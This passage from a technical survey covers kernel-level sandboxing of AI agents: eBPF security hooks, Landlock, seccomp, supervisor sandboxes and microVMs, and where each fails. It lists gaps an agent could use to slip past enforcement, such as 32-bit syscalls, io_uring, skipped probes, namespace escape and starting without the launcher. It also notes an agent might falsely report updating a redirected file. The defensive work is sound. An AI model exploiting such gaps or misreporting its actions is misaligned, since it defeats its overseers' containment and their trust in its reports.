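Refusing unknown writes is practical because most programs write to only a few places. One that is easy to forget is `/dev/null`, which scripts constantly open to discard output. Refusing unknown reads is much harder, since programs read libraries, fonts, time zones and configuration from all over the system.

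Because this rule allows unknown reads, it doesn't fully meet the last condition. If the administrator forgets to list a file of passwords, the agent can read it. A container that includes only the files the agent needs is better than a long list of exceptions. Rules for network connections also limit the damage.

### Why the hook can't wait for an answer

A seccomp notification can make the caller wait while the user decides whether to allow an unexpected open, but an eBPF program on a security hook can't. Even a sleepable program has no helper function that lets it wait for a person or a user-space service to reply.

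Locks would be a problem even if such a helper existed. The kernel locks the parent directory before it calls `inode_create`. If the hook waited ten minutes for an answer, no other program could create or delete anything in that directory during that time, and some lookups would hang too. If the service that asks the user also had to create a file there, neither the service nor the agent could continue.

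Wang's proposal for Landlock works around this. When a creation hook has to refuse something, it queues a notification and returns immediately. The process waits for the supervisor later, outside the hook. The supervisor can't approve the original check by then, so it adds a rule that permits the access. Suess points out that waiting can still cause deadlocks. For example, a program might accidentally apply the restrictions to all its threads, including the one that runs the supervisor.

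Fanotify, the kernel's file notification system, can hold up an open by sending a permission event to a service and waiting for it to allow or deny the open. Antivirus programs use this to scan files before they are opened. On local filesystems, the kernel sends the event just after `file_open`, when it no longer holds the directory's lock. An administrator can therefore use eBPF to decide the clear cases and fanotify to refer the doubtful ones to a service.

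With this combination, a new file already exists by the time the service receives the event, so refusing the open call leaves an empty file behind. Suess also notes that fanotify has no permission events for creating, deleting or renaming files, and that a service needs `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` to make callers wait.

Liu tried to add eBPF to fanotify so that a small program could answer most events in the kernel and leave the rest to the service. Kernel developers hadn't accepted the change by October 2025, partly because the proposed helper for checking whether a file was inside a directory was hardly faster than walking up the path, and partly because BPF LSM was already good enough for most uses.

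With eBPF alone, an approval has to happen after a refusal:

1. The hook refuses the open and writes a record to a buffer.
2. A service reads the record and asks the user.
3. If the user agrees, the service adds an entry to a map.
4. The agent tries again.

The agent may be able to retry, but the program it was running may not. A build that fails after an hour because of one refused file may have to start again. The new entry also allows more than the user approved, because it permits every later open of that file until the service removes it. The eBPF program could delete the entry after one use, but many programs open the same file several times during what the user sees as a single action.

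If the buffer is full, the user never receives the request, but this shouldn't affect the decision. ContractWarden keeps the decision separate from the request, so a full buffer can't turn a refusal into permission. ContractWarden also counts the records it loses. Most of these problems disappear if the user approves a list of files before the run, as ContractWarden requires. Requests during the run are then rare, and the harness can handle many of them before it starts a command.

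### Redirecting an open to another file

An eBPF program on `connect4` can redirect a connection to a different address, but one on `file_open` can only allow or refuse the open. At a Linux conference in December 2025, Wisehart suggested letting eBPF redirect opens as well.

Meta wants this because its agents run older programs that expect certain files in certain places. For example, an agent behind a decrypting proxy could open the system's list of trusted certificates and get a copy that includes the proxy's certificate, while other users still get the original.

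BpfJailer currently does this with a mount namespace, which gives a group of processes its own view of the directory tree, and bind mounts, which put the replacement files in place. The process has to enter the namespace when it starts, and adding that step to an older program or its launcher can be much harder than recognising the process with eBPF. Wisehart also warned that agents keep broad privileges inside their restrictions and could learn to escape a namespace.

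Redirection could also protect data. An agent that opened `data.csv` for writing could get a private copy and continue without an error. But it might then report that it had updated the file when the original hadn't changed. Returning EPERM is safer unless someone later reviews the copy and decides whether to keep it.

Wisehart said that redirection would need several new helpers and hooks but didn't specify them. The order of an open suggests what they would have to do:

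- A hook has to run after the kernel has found the directory but before it creates a file. `file_open` is too late for this, and its return value can only report an error.
- A helper has to give the kernel another file as an object it has already found. If the eBPF program supplied a path as text, the path could lead somewhere else by the time the kernel followed it.
- The kernel has to repeat its permission checks on the replacement. Otherwise, a redirection could give the agent access to a file that its user can't open.
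- Calls such as `stat` and `rename` need matching hooks. A program that checks a file's size by name before opening it would otherwise get the size of the original.

The enforcer would also have to keep a reference to each replacement file, probably in a map. In the fanotify work, Liu warns that holding a reference to a directory in a map could prevent an administrator from unmounting its filesystem.

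The new helpers would probably be kfuncs, kernel functions that eBPF programs may call. Kernel developers disagree about where kfuncs for security modules belong. Moore (2026), replying in July to *BPF interface for applying Landlock rulesets*, wrote that the debate didn't seem close to a resolution and that this added risk to those patches. A proposal for redirecting opens would probably face the same dispute, and filesystem developers would probably object to changing which file a path leads to.

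## Making the same policy hold on different kernels

The same eBPF programs can enforce a policy on one machine and fail on another, because Linux kernels differ in version, build options and boot settings. This can happen in three ways:

- The kernel rejects a program, or the program never attaches to its hook.
- All the programs attach, but the agent can reach a file or the network by a route that none of them covers.
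- The programs cover every route, but the kernel sometimes skips one of them.

The main evidence is Fournier's January 2026 account of Datadog's security product on kernels from 4.15 onwards. Tarazi and a colleague from Isovalent, the company behind Tetragon, demonstrated several of the same failures in a talk at FOSDEM 2026, an open-source software conference.

### Programs that do not load

The verifier changes between kernel versions, so it can reject a program on one kernel and accept it on another. Early versions allowed 4,096 instructions per program, and Linux 5.2 raised the limit to one million. In the kernel source, the old limit now applies only to loaders without `CAP_BPF` or broader rights, although Trail of Bits wrote in 2023 that a program could still be only 4,096 instructions long. Every kernel with BPF LSM has the higher limit. A fairly short program can still reach the one-million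 limit, because the verifier counts an instruction again each time it checks it on another path. Loops with several branches, such as a walk up a directory tree, can reach it quickly.

A kernel upgrade can stop a working enforcer from loading, because newer kernels are sometimes stricter. Fournier gives the example of tail calls, in which one eBPF program hands over to another. Since Linux 6.11, the verifier has also required both programs to attach to the same hook.

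The kernel may also lack a helper that a program calls. For instance, programs that run on each packet in a cgroup could not get the current process number before Linux 6.10. Lockdown mode, which limits what even root can do to the kernel, may disable other helpers.

**Changed structures.** The deletion program shown earlier reads an inode's number from the field `i_ino`. In the compiled bytecode, this is a read at a fixed distance from the start of the inode's record, say 64 bytes. If another kernel has an extra field before `i_ino`, the distance might be 72 bytes. The program would then read the wrong data, find no match in its map and allow the deletion. Load-time relocation prevents this:

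1. The compiler stores a note with the bytecode that this instruction reads `i_ino` in an inode.
2. The running kernel describes its own structures in `/sys/kernel/btf/vmlinux`, in the BPF Type Format (BTF).
3. The loader looks up `i_ino` there and finds 72.
4. It changes the distance in the instruction before it passes the program to the kernel.

Developers call this CO-RE, for "compile once, run everywhere". It can't supply a missing helper or detect when a field has kept its name but changed its meaning. For kernels without BTF, Datadog's product tries to work out the distances while running, and as a last resort uses a list prepared for each kernel version. These fallbacks wouldn't help an enforcer built on security hooks, because the loader also needs BTF to find the hook, and the program can't attach without it.

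Kprobes depend on the names and arguments of kernel functions. Before Linux 5.12, the second argument of `vfs_unlink` was the directory entry to delete. Linux 5.12 added a new first argument, so the second became the parent directory's inode. A kprobe written for the old order still attaches to the new kernel but reads the wrong object.

The compiler can break a kprobe even if nobody changes the source code. It may add a suffix to the function's name, in which case the kprobe fails to attach and the loader at least reports an error. It may also inline the function, which means copying its code into the places that call it. Tarazi's colleague demonstrated this with a small program outside the kernel. The function's name was still in the symbol table and the probe attached without an error, but the probe never ran because the caller used its own copy of the code. In another demonstration, GCC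 split a function in two. A short early exit kept the original name and the rest moved to a function with a suffix, so the probe on the original name recorded nothing.

To reduce these problems, Datadog prefers functions that the kernel explicitly exports to its modules. Security hooks are better still, since each has its own function for eBPF programs to attach to, but they can change too. *An opinion about Linux security* (Smalley, 2025) quotes a discussion in which the security-module developer Casey Schaufler described the LSM interfaces as "fluid". For example, a loader that requires the `file_truncate` hook will fail on kernels before 6.2.

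**Kernels without an active BPF LSM.** A kernel can contain BPF LSM without using it. According to Aqua Security's *LSM BPF Support*, many popular distributions build it in but leave `bpf` out of the list of security modules that start at boot. The file `/sys/kernel/security/lsm` lists the active ones. To add `bpf`, an administrator has to repeat the existing modules in the boot settings, because the new list replaces the old one:

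```
lsm=landlock,lockdown,yama,integrity,apparmor,bpf
```

Setting `lsm=bpf` alone would turn off AppArmor and the others.

On a kernel that was built with BPF LSM but started without it, a security-hook program can load and attach normally but never run, because the kernel doesn't call BPF LSM's functions. This is dangerous because the policy appears to be active while every deletion goes ahead.

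The same mistake could crash a machine if the enforcer used inode storage. At boot, BPF LSM normally receives its own place in each inode's security data. Without that step, the storage map used the wrong place and could erase the address of a function that the kernel was about to run. A July 2026 fix by Matt Bobrowski, included in Linux 6.6.152, stops the kernel from creating the map in that case.

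**Arm processors.** On 64-bit Arm, BPF LSM has worked only since Linux 6.4, according to Aqua Security. Versions 5.7 to 6.3 lacked the code that redirects a kernel function to an eBPF program, so attaching a program returned an error. Arm kernels from 6.4 onward must also be built with `CONFIG_DYNAMIC_FTRACE_WITH_DIRECT_CALLS`. A policy developed on a PC can therefore fail on an Arm cloud server with the same kernel version.

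### Routes that a system-call probe misses

An enforcer that probes syscalls needs a complete list of the calls that can delete a file, open one or make a connection. A 64-bit PC kernel can usually run 32-bit programs too, and their calls have different numbers:

| Number | Call from a 64-bit program | Call from a 32-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | `mprotect` | `unlink` |
| 87 | `unlink` | `swapon` |
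| 263 | `unlinkat` | `timer_delete` |
| 301 | `fanotify_mark` | `unlinkat` |

An eBPF program that checks only for syscall numbers 87 and 263 misses every deletion by a 32-bit program, and may treat the removal of a timer as a file deletion. Fournier warns that the tracepoints for individual syscalls don't run for 32-bit programs on a 64-bit kernel. The general `sys_enter` tracepoint does run, but the eBPF program then has to read a flag in the kernel's record of the task to tell which set of numbers applies, and the flag's location depends on the kernel version. Connections are harder to handle than deletions because many 32-bit programs make them through `socketcall`, a single syscall that covers most network operations.

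An agent can run into this gap by accident if a project includes an old 32-bit build tool or tests a 32-bit version of its software.

New kernel versions also add system calls. Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, so an enforcer that covered every way of opening a file on 5.5 no longer did after the upgrade, until it was updated to handle the new call.

A probe on `unlinkat` also misses deletions through io_uring. A process writes these requests into memory it shares with the kernel, and the syscall that submits them doesn't name any file.

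Security hooks cover these routes because they come later, in code that all the routes share:

```
64-bit unlink, unlinkat ----+
32-bit unlink, unlinkat ----+--> shared deletion code --> inode_unlink --> filesystem
io_uring deletion request --+
```

Opening a file works similarly, and `openat2` also reaches `file_open`. New ways to delete or open a file will normally use the shared code too, because it contains the permission checks and the locking. But a new kernel feature can bypass a hook, as TCP Fast Open did with `socket_connect`, so administrators still need to follow new features.

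**Recognising the agent behind io_uring.** The kernel sometimes runs io_uring operations in a separate worker thread. Since Linux 5.12, that thread has belonged to the process that made the request, so a label on the process's thread-group leader covers it. In earlier kernels, the worker is a kernel thread with no label, so the hook would allow the operation.

**Restricting io_uring.** Current kernels offer several ways to turn io_uring off or limit it:

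| Control | Available since | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `kernel.io_uring_disabled` | Linux 6.6 | 1 limits new use to privileged processes and one chosen group, and 2 blocks new use for everyone |
| `uring_allowed` security hook | Linux 6.15 | An eBPF program can refuse io_uring to the agent alone |
| io_uring filters | Linux 7.0 | A process can limit the operations that it and its children may request |

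The `kernel.io_uring_disabled` setting doesn't stop a process that has already set up io_uring, so it has to be in place before the agent starts. An enforcer that uses security hooks on Linux 5.12 or later can control deletions without blocking io_uring. An enforcer has to block io_uring if it relies on syscall probes, or if it runs on an older kernel and identifies the agent by the current process.

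Fournier also lists unusual ways to run a program, such as scripts that name their own interpreter. These matter for rules about commands but much less for rules about deletions, because the agent's label stays in place whichever program it runs. Programs that the kernel starts are an exception. With older cgroups, for example, the kernel can run a clean-up program when a group's last process exits. That program isn't a child of the agent, so it doesn't inherit the label. An agent without root normally can't set this up.

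### Runs that the kernel skips

An eBPF program can be attached to the right function and still miss some calls. A return probe needs a slot for each call in progress, so it misses calls when the slots run out. If a return probe on `connect` has 100 slots and a test suite opens 130 connections to a slow server at once, the probe doesn't run when the last 30 calls return.

Fournier raises the number of slots as far as is safe, but a limit remains. Trail of Bits gives a cap of 4,096 for Linux 6.4.5.

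The kernel skips an ordinary kprobe if the same processor is already running another one, because running one inside another could overflow the kernel's stack or corrupt its state. This can happen when a device such as a network card interrupts the processor during a kprobe and the interrupt's code reaches a function with another kprobe.

Tarazi describes another check, which the kernel makes just before running a kprobe's eBPF program. The kernel skips the program if another such program is already running on the same processor. In one example from the talk, a kprobe program on `openat2` prints a message and has to wait for a lock. The wait triggers a tracepoint, and the kernel skips the tracepoint's program because the first program hasn't finished. The kernel skips a function-entry program only if that same program is already running on the processor.

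Whether a skip occurs depends on timing. A test that deletes one file on an idle machine will almost never trigger one. During a parallel build, many more calls are in progress and interrupts are more frequent, so the same program may miss a few events. The kernel also matters, because its version and build options determine which of three kprobe implementations it uses. The slowest relies on breakpoints, which gives an interrupt more time to arrive.

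An administrator may therefore find a single forbidden operation in the middle of a busy run and be unable to reproduce it. This looks like a check-to-use race, but in a race the eBPF program runs, whereas here the kernel skips it. `bpftool prog show` can help tell the two apart because it prints a `recursion_misses` count for programs the kernel has skipped. The count doesn't include return probes that had no slot, or kprobes that the kernel skipped before it reached the eBPF program.

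| Cause of the skip | What it affects | Does it affect security hooks? |
|---|---|---|
| Too many calls in progress | Return probes | No |
| Another kprobe running on the processor | Kprobes | No |
| Another eBPF program running on the processor | Programs on kprobes and some tracepoints | No |
| The same program already running on the processor | Function-entry programs | Only on older kernels |
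| A kernel module that unloads and reloads | Probes on functions inside that module | No, because the hooks are in the main kernel |

Security hooks had the "same program" problem until Lau (2022) removed the check that caused it. If a sleepable program was waiting for memory and another process on the same processor reached the same hook, the kernel treated this as the program calling itself and skipped the second run. A skipped program can't return EPERM, so the operation went ahead. Lau removed the check on the grounds that the kernel doesn't call a security hook from within that same hook.

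Lau's original patch was part of a series that also addressed unnecessary failures in task storage. Before the series, a guard could make a lookup fail because another program on the same processor was using task storage. A hook that treats a missing label as "not the agent" would then allow the deletion. Hung (2025) confirms that security-hook programs can still use the lookups without this guard.

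The patch went into Linux 6.2, and maintainers later put it up for review for the 6.1 series. Two machines running Linux 6.1 may therefore behave differently, depending on their exact releases.

ContractWarden uses a tracepoint program to copy its labels to child processes, and the kernel still applies the check to programs of that type. The kernel is unlikely to skip the copy, because processes don't normally start while the copying program is running. If it did skip the copy, the child would run without restrictions. Copying the label at the `task_alloc` hook avoids the problem.

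### Other eBPF tools on the same machine

Two machines with identical kernels can still behave differently if one runs another eBPF tool. In 2022, Datadog's product and Cilium both attached programs that handled packets on the same network interfaces. Cilium always gave its program the same identifier. Datadog's program sometimes loaded first and received that identifier, and Cilium then replaced it with its own. After the replacement, Datadog's clean-up code treated its own program as out of date and deleted Cilium's program instead. Containers lost their network connections, although each product worked correctly alone.

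Datadog changed its product to let network tools run first and to delete much less during clean-up. An enforcer has a similar problem if it identifies the programs to remove by their position on a cgroup, so it should remove only the links it created.

Fournier reports that cloud providers usually block eBPF on managed and serverless computing services, where the customer doesn't control the kernel. An administrator who wants kernel rules for an agent needs to run the agent on a virtual machine or a physical server instead.

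### Which versions have the features

The versions below are for the standard kernel on a 64-bit PC unless the table says otherwise.

| Feature | Linux version | What the enforcer uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Cgroup programs on `connect4` and `connect6` | 4.17 | Limits on destinations |
| Cgroup programs on `sendmsg4` and `sendmsg6` | 4.18 | Datagrams sent without connecting |
| `pidfd_open` | 5.3 | Labelling the right process before it starts |
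| BPF LSM | 5.7 | Refusing deletions and opens |
| BPF LSM on 64-bit Arm | 6.4 | The same |
| Ring buffer | 5.8 | Sending log records to user space |
| Inode storage | 5.10 | Marking individual files |
| Task storage in security-hook programs | 5.11 | Recognising the agent |
| Task storage in tracing programs | 5.13 | Copying labels from a tracepoint |
| Security-hook program on a single cgroup | 6.0 | Rules for one agent |
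| `userns_create` hook | 6.1 | Blocking new user namespaces |
| `file_truncate` hook | 6.2 | Blocking truncation of open files |
| No recursion check on security hooks | 6.2 | Avoiding skipped runs |

A simple enforcer could therefore run on Linux 5.11 if it copies labels at `task_alloc` and uses `path_truncate`. It would lack some protections, and on that version it couldn't trace io_uring's worker threads back to the agent.

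The published systems use much newer kernels:

| System | Version | What the version means |
|---|---|---|
| BpfJailer | 6.9 or later | Required for matching paths, which originally needed 6.4 |
| ActPlane | 6.15 | Zheng and colleagues ran their tests on 6.15.11 |
| ContractWarden | 7.0 | Cui and colleagues ran the security tests on it |

Only some of these kernel versions are minimums. Wisehart gives 6.9 as a requirement, whereas Zheng and colleagues report only the kernel they used. According to Cui and colleagues, the version of ActPlane they compared needs 6.15. They also measured ContractWarden's speed on 6.15, so it doesn't require 7.0. The features it needs have all existed since 5.13, but Cui and colleagues leave tests on several kernels to future work, so administrators with older kernels should treat it as untested there.

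A kernel's version number is also only a rough guide to what it supports, since distributions add newer features to older kernels and leave others out at build time. It is safer for the enforcer to check for each feature.

### Refusing to start the agent

Datadog's loading library lets developers list the eBPF programs that a product requires. If any of them fails to load or attach, the product doesn't start, and it prints an error that explains why. The open-source library kfeatures provides a similar check for kernel features and names the missing one.

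For an agent, the launcher makes this check. It could work as follows:

1. The launcher checks that `bpf` is in `/sys/kernel/security/lsm`, that `/sys/kernel/btf/vmlinux` exists, and that the machine uses version 2 cgroups.
2. For each hook in the policy, it looks for the hook in the kernel's type information. If a hook is missing, it uses a substitute from a fixed list or stops.
3. It loads, attaches and pins every program. If the verifier rejects one, it saves the verifier's message and stops.
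4. It compares the attached programs with the list of required ones.
5. It starts a short-lived test process with the agent's label. This process tries to delete, replace and truncate files in a protected test directory, and to connect to a forbidden address.
6. It checks that each call returned EPERM and that the files are unchanged. An unlabelled process then repeats the file operations on copies in the same directory, and these must succeed.
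7. It labels the agent's first process, installs the agent's own policy and lets the process start.

If any step fails, the agent doesn't start. Step 5 is necessary because a program can attach to a hook that the kernel never calls. Step 6 catches a rule that blocks everyone.

Aqua Security's tool for checking BPF LSM returns 0 if the kernel supports it, 1 if it doesn't, and 2 if the check itself failed, for example because the tool didn't have root. The launcher should continue only on 0, because a script that stops only on 1 would also start the agent when the check failed.

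The list of substitutes in step 2 might look like this:

| Missing feature | Substitute | If there is no substitute |
|---|---|---|
| `file_truncate` | `path_truncate` on kernels before 6.2 | Stop |
| `userns_create` | Turn off user namespaces for the whole machine | Stop if the policy depends on path names |
| `uring_allowed` | The `kernel.io_uring_disabled` setting | Stop if the enforcer can't identify io_uring's workers |
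| Task storage | A check of the caller's cgroup | Stop |
| Ring buffer | An older type of buffer | Continue, because only the log is affected |
| `inode_unlink` | None | Stop |

Some tools keep running instead. AegisBPF's *Kernel Compatibility Matrix* describes an audit-only mode for machines where the kernel doesn't support full enforcement. That is reasonable for a monitoring tool, since a record of events is better than nothing. But if an agent has access to important files, the record only shows a deletion after the data is gone. For such an agent, audit-only mode makes sense only if the administrator selects it for a trial run.

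Refusing to start also has a drawback, because one kernel update could stop every agent in a company. Fournier describes how Datadog tests new versions on its own machines before releasing them gradually. An administrator can handle kernel updates similarly by running the start-up checks on one machine before updating the rest, and can also keep the previous kernel available to boot.

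## Landlock, seccomp and virtual machines as alternatives or further layers

Loading an eBPF enforcer requires root access and a kernel with BPF LSM enabled. A developer who wants to restrict one agent on a company laptop may have neither. Landlock and seccomp work without root, and a virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel. Any of the three can replace the eBPF enforcer or be used alongside it.

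### How a process restricts itself with Landlock

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, is a security module with which a process limits its own access. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes how a program uses it:

1. The process creates a ruleset and lists the rights it covers, such as deleting files. Landlock refuses everything on this list by default.
2. It adds rules that give some of these rights back, each for one port or for one directory and everything below it.
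3. It gives up the ability to gain privileges through programs such as `sudo`, then applies the ruleset to itself.

The kernel copies the restrictions to every child the process starts afterwards. No process can remove them, but a restricted process can add more rulesets, up to 16 in total. A launcher can take these steps in a new process just before `execve`, so the agent needs no changes.

An earlier edition of the manual, Salaün (2025), in *Landlock*, defines most of the rights that matter for deletions and connections:

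| Right | What it covers | Landlock version |
|---|---|---|
| `REMOVE_FILE` | Deleting or renaming a file | 1 |
| `REMOVE_DIR` | Removing an empty directory or renaming a directory | 1 |
| `WRITE_FILE` | Opening a file for writing | 1 |
| `REFER` | Moving or linking a file into another directory | 2 |
| `TRUNCATE` | Shortening a file | 3 |
| `CONNECT_TCP` | TCP connections to a port | 4 |
| `RESOLVE_UNIX` | Connections to Unix sockets that have a path | 9 |
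| `CONNECT_SEND_UDP` | UDP traffic to a port | 10 |

If the launcher lists all the file rights and gives them back only for a few scratch directories, `rm data.csv`, `mv new.csv data.csv` and `cp new.csv data.csv` all fail. Landlock also blocks linking or moving a file into a directory where the process would have more rights over it, so the agent can't link `data.csv` into a scratch directory and empty it through the link. An eBPF enforcer needs a separate program on `inode_link` to prevent this.

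Landlock reached version 11 with Linux 7.3. According to *[PATCH v2 3/3] landlock* (2026), a process can now give up the ability to gain new privileges and apply its ruleset in a single call. Linux 7.3 also adds tracepoints for Landlock's refusals (Salaün (2026), *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*). An eBPF program can use these to log calls that Landlock refuses before the enforcer's own hook runs.

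### What Landlock cannot express

Landlock rules can't remove a right inside an allowed directory. Within one ruleset, Landlock permits an operation if any rule along the path permits it. It therefore can't express the deletion table given earlier, which allows `project` but refuses `project/data`. The developer has to allow `project/src`, `project/build` and the other subdirectories one by one, and the agent then can't create new files directly in `project`. Moving the data out of the project is usually easier.

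For connections, Landlock checks the port but not the address. An agent allowed to use port 443 can reach any server on that port, including the cloud provider that stored PocketOS's database. Landlock alone can't restrict the agent to one proxy at 10.0.0.5.

The 2025 edition also lists operations that Landlock can't restrict, including `chmod`, `chown` and `setxattr`. Landlock's rules don't apply to files that the process opened before it restricted itself. On some filesystems, a process that is allowed to write to a file but not truncate it can still shorten it with `fallocate`, so Salaün recommends granting both rights or neither. In containers, a rule on one layer of an overlay filesystem doesn't cover the combined directory that the agent uses.

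The manual's sample code continues without any restrictions if the kernel lacks Landlock, and if the kernel has an older Landlock version, it drops the rights that version doesn't support. That suits an application that restricts itself as a precaution, but a launcher for an agent should stop instead, as it should when an eBPF hook is missing.

### Landlock or an eBPF enforcer

Meta considered existing security modules before it built BpfJailer. Wisehart gives these reasons against them:

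- SELinux was slow, and Meta has removed it completely.
- AppArmor lacked some required features and worked only with paths.
- Landlock also lacked features, and each process has to enrol itself.

BpfJailer can restrict programs that don't cooperate, check signatures and redirect traffic through a proxy. Meta can change BpfJailer's eBPF code without waiting for a new kernel.

Wisehart doesn't say which features Landlock lacked. Some gaps may have closed since that December 2025 talk, because Landlock's rules for UDP and for Unix sockets with a path are newer. Landlock still needs cooperation. The patch series *BPF interface for applying Landlock rulesets* explains that applying Landlock across a whole machine means wrapping every way of starting a program. In *[RFC PATCH 06/20] bpf* (2026), Moore objected to an earlier version of the series because it added an interface specific to one security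 module.

For a single agent, Landlock is simpler than eBPF. It has no maps for an attacker to empty and no links that disappear if the loader crashes before pinning them. The kernel passes the restrictions on to child processes, so the developer doesn't have to write code to label each one. The agent's processes stay restricted even if it becomes root. However, a user can avoid the restrictions by starting the agent without the launcher. That hardly matters to a developer who chose the limits, but it does to a company that wants them on every agent. Nobody can relax a ruleset during a run either, so if someone forgot to include a directory, they have to restart the agent.

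Several agent sandboxes use Landlock, including NVIDIA's OpenShell. Help Net Security's *Nono* describes an open-source sandbox that uses Landlock on Linux and a similar feature, Seatbelt, on macOS. Nono can give each tool call its own file and network access, which ends when the call finishes. The tool receives a placeholder for any access key it needs, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real key to approved requests. The article relies on descriptions from the developer and a user, and reports no tests.

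### What seccomp adds

A seccomp filter can refuse system calls that no Landlock access right covers. Like Landlock, it works without root, passes to child processes and stays in place for the life of the process. A filter might refuse `ptrace`, `bpf` and the calls that set up io_uring, none of which an ordinary build needs. This enforces the policy and also reduces the kernel code that the agent can reach.

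A seccomp filter can't read file names, so it is a poor way to fill some of Landlock's other gaps. For example, it can't refuse `chmod` for one file without refusing it for all, which breaks any build that marks a script as executable. Deciding file by file requires a seccomp notification to a supervisor process.

### Sandlock: static rules with a supervisor

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock, seccomp filters and notifications in a sandbox for developers' own machines. It uses Landlock or a filter for any rule the developer can set before the command starts, and sends only the remaining calls to a supervisor. It refuses any call that none of these can decide without a race condition. Sandlock requires at least Landlock version 6, which arrived with Linux 6.12.

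For `connect`, the supervisor avoids the check-to-use race by making the call itself with its own copy of the destination address. It connects a duplicate of the caller's socket, so the caller can then use the connection. The supervisor looks up permitted host names only once, when the sandbox starts. This prevents a later DNS answer from redirecting the agent, but during a long session a service may move to an address that isn't on the list.

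`execve` is harder, because the supervisor can't start a program on another process's behalf. The kernel has to continue the original call and read its arguments from memory again. Sandlock therefore uses the kernel's debugging interface to freeze every thread and process that could change the memory holding those arguments. If the machine doesn't permit this, the call fails with EPERM.

The application that runs the agent can use these pauses to tighten the policy. For example, `npm install` needs the network to download packages, but the tests that follow may not, so the application can remove network access when the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng treat the command's name only as a signal, since a program can run under another name.

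Sandlock can also make file changes reversible. The supervisor redirects writes and deletions to a separate directory, so the agent's `rm data.csv` appears to succeed while the original stays on disk. When the command finishes, the developer can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. This would help protect the project's source code, which deletion rules leave exposed.

Wang and Zheng measured the costs on a six-core AMD laptop processor with Linux 6.18:

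| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running `/bin/echo` | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Redis database, writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Median round trip for a message of 256 bytes | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The Redis test used static rules, which the kernel applies without involving the supervisor. The last row shows the delay when the supervisor handles every message. An extra 35 microseconds is negligible for a request to a language model. Wang and Zheng give no figures for supervised file operations, although a large build performs many thousands of them. They ran ten checks of permitted and forbidden actions, and Sandlock gave the right result in each. None of the checks involved an attempt to exploit a race condition.

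Salaün warns that user-space sandbox managers can have race conditions and track the kernel's state incorrectly. Janus had both problems. Sandlock deals with the races and leaves fixed path rules to Landlock, but its supervisor must still interpret paths correctly when it redirects a file operation.

### ClawLess and the system-call boundary

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an agent will eventually become malicious. Its policies set permissions for files, sockets and other objects, and those permissions can depend on earlier events. For example, a policy can forbid the agent to write to outbound sockets once it has read a sensitive file. An automated solver checks the policy for mistakes, such as giving a downloaded script more permissions than the agent that runs it.

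A compiler then turns the policy into rules for individual system calls. The agent runs inside gVisor, described below. An eBPF program on the general `sys_enter` tracepoint reads each call's number and passes control to the handler for that call. The handler for `read` uses the file descriptor to look up the file's path in a map, then compares the path with the policy.

This design shares the weaknesses of other checks at the system-call boundary, including a descriptor map that can become wrong and a tracepoint that can't block a call. gVisor could block the call, but Lu and colleagues don't explain what stops a call that breaks the policy, and they report no measurements. The solver can show that a policy is consistent, but not that the kernel enforces it. Security hooks would be a more reliable place to enforce the same rules.

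### User-space kernels and small virtual machines

A program that exploits a flaw to take control of the kernel can bypass every security mechanism inside that kernel. Administrators who expect hostile code therefore often put another layer between the agent and the host's kernel.

A user-space kernel such as Google's gVisor is an ordinary program that carries out most of the agent's system calls itself. Programs such as Firecracker run microVMs, which are small virtual machines that each have their own complete kernel. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM over Sandlock for hostile code on machines that several customers share.

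gVisor gives the agent direct access to much less of the host than Docker does, and this is a better argument for it than counts of published vulnerabilities. Lu and colleagues counted 37 over ten years for Docker, which shares the host's kernel, and one for user-space kernels. The comparison is weak because such counts also depend on how many people use a product and look for flaws in it.

The extra layer takes time to start. Wang and Zheng list about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, though they didn't benchmark either. The delay is trivial if the agent spends an hour in one virtual machine, but noticeable if each short command gets a new one. Some build tools also depend on details of Linux that gVisor doesn't reproduce exactly.

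If the agent runs in a virtual machine, eBPF rules against deleting files on its virtual disk have to be enforced inside that machine, where the agent must not be root. The host's kernel receives such a deletion only as writes to a disk image, so a program on the host's `inode_unlink` hook doesn't run. When the agent deletes a file in a directory shared from the host, a file-sharing service on the host normally performs the deletion, so the host's rules have to recognise that service.

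A virtual machine also doesn't protect files that the administrator shares with write access. If the whole project is writable, the agent can delete all of it. Sharing `project` as writable and `project/data` as read-only protects the data, and this works with an ordinary container too. It is often the simplest way to get the exception that Landlock can't express.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's actions at the edge of a microVM. File operations pass through a filesystem that the host controls, and network requests pass through a decrypting proxy. A deletion gets the same check whether it comes from a tool call or a script. KAIROS can allow an operation, refuse it or hold it back. When it holds back a file change, the agent continues with its own view of the files, which includes the change, while the real files stay as they were.

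The check adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. Hempel and colleagues call this negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond, but it may matter when installing packages. An installation that performs 40,000 checked file operations one after another would take over a minute longer.

### What no rule for a single call can judge

An agent might delete `/srv/test/orders.csv`, in a directory where the policy permits deletion. This is correct if the user asked it to clean up old test data, but a serious mistake if the user asked for a report on that data. The process, path and system call are the same in both cases, so an eBPF program cannot allow one deletion and refuse the other.

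*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) bases its specification for agent security on the difference between actions that are always forbidden and actions that are acceptable or not depending on what the user asked for and what the agent has already done. A fixed rule can block the first kind, such as `rm -rf /`. For the second kind, a system has to check that context and may have to postpone the decision until it has more information.

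Errico rates kernel rules as the hardest to bypass of the four designs in the specification, but says they have the least information about what an action means. Code inside the agent's software can read the user's request but is easier to bypass. Under the specification, a product that uses only eBPF does not qualify as conformant. Errico recommends eBPF as a backstop behind a system that can evaluate context.

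Errico's argument is convincing about purpose but goes too far on combinations of actions. Errico says the kernel needs the application's help to detect whether an agent is sending data out after reading a sensitive file. ContractWarden blocked that sequence using kernel events alone, though its method also causes some needless restrictions.

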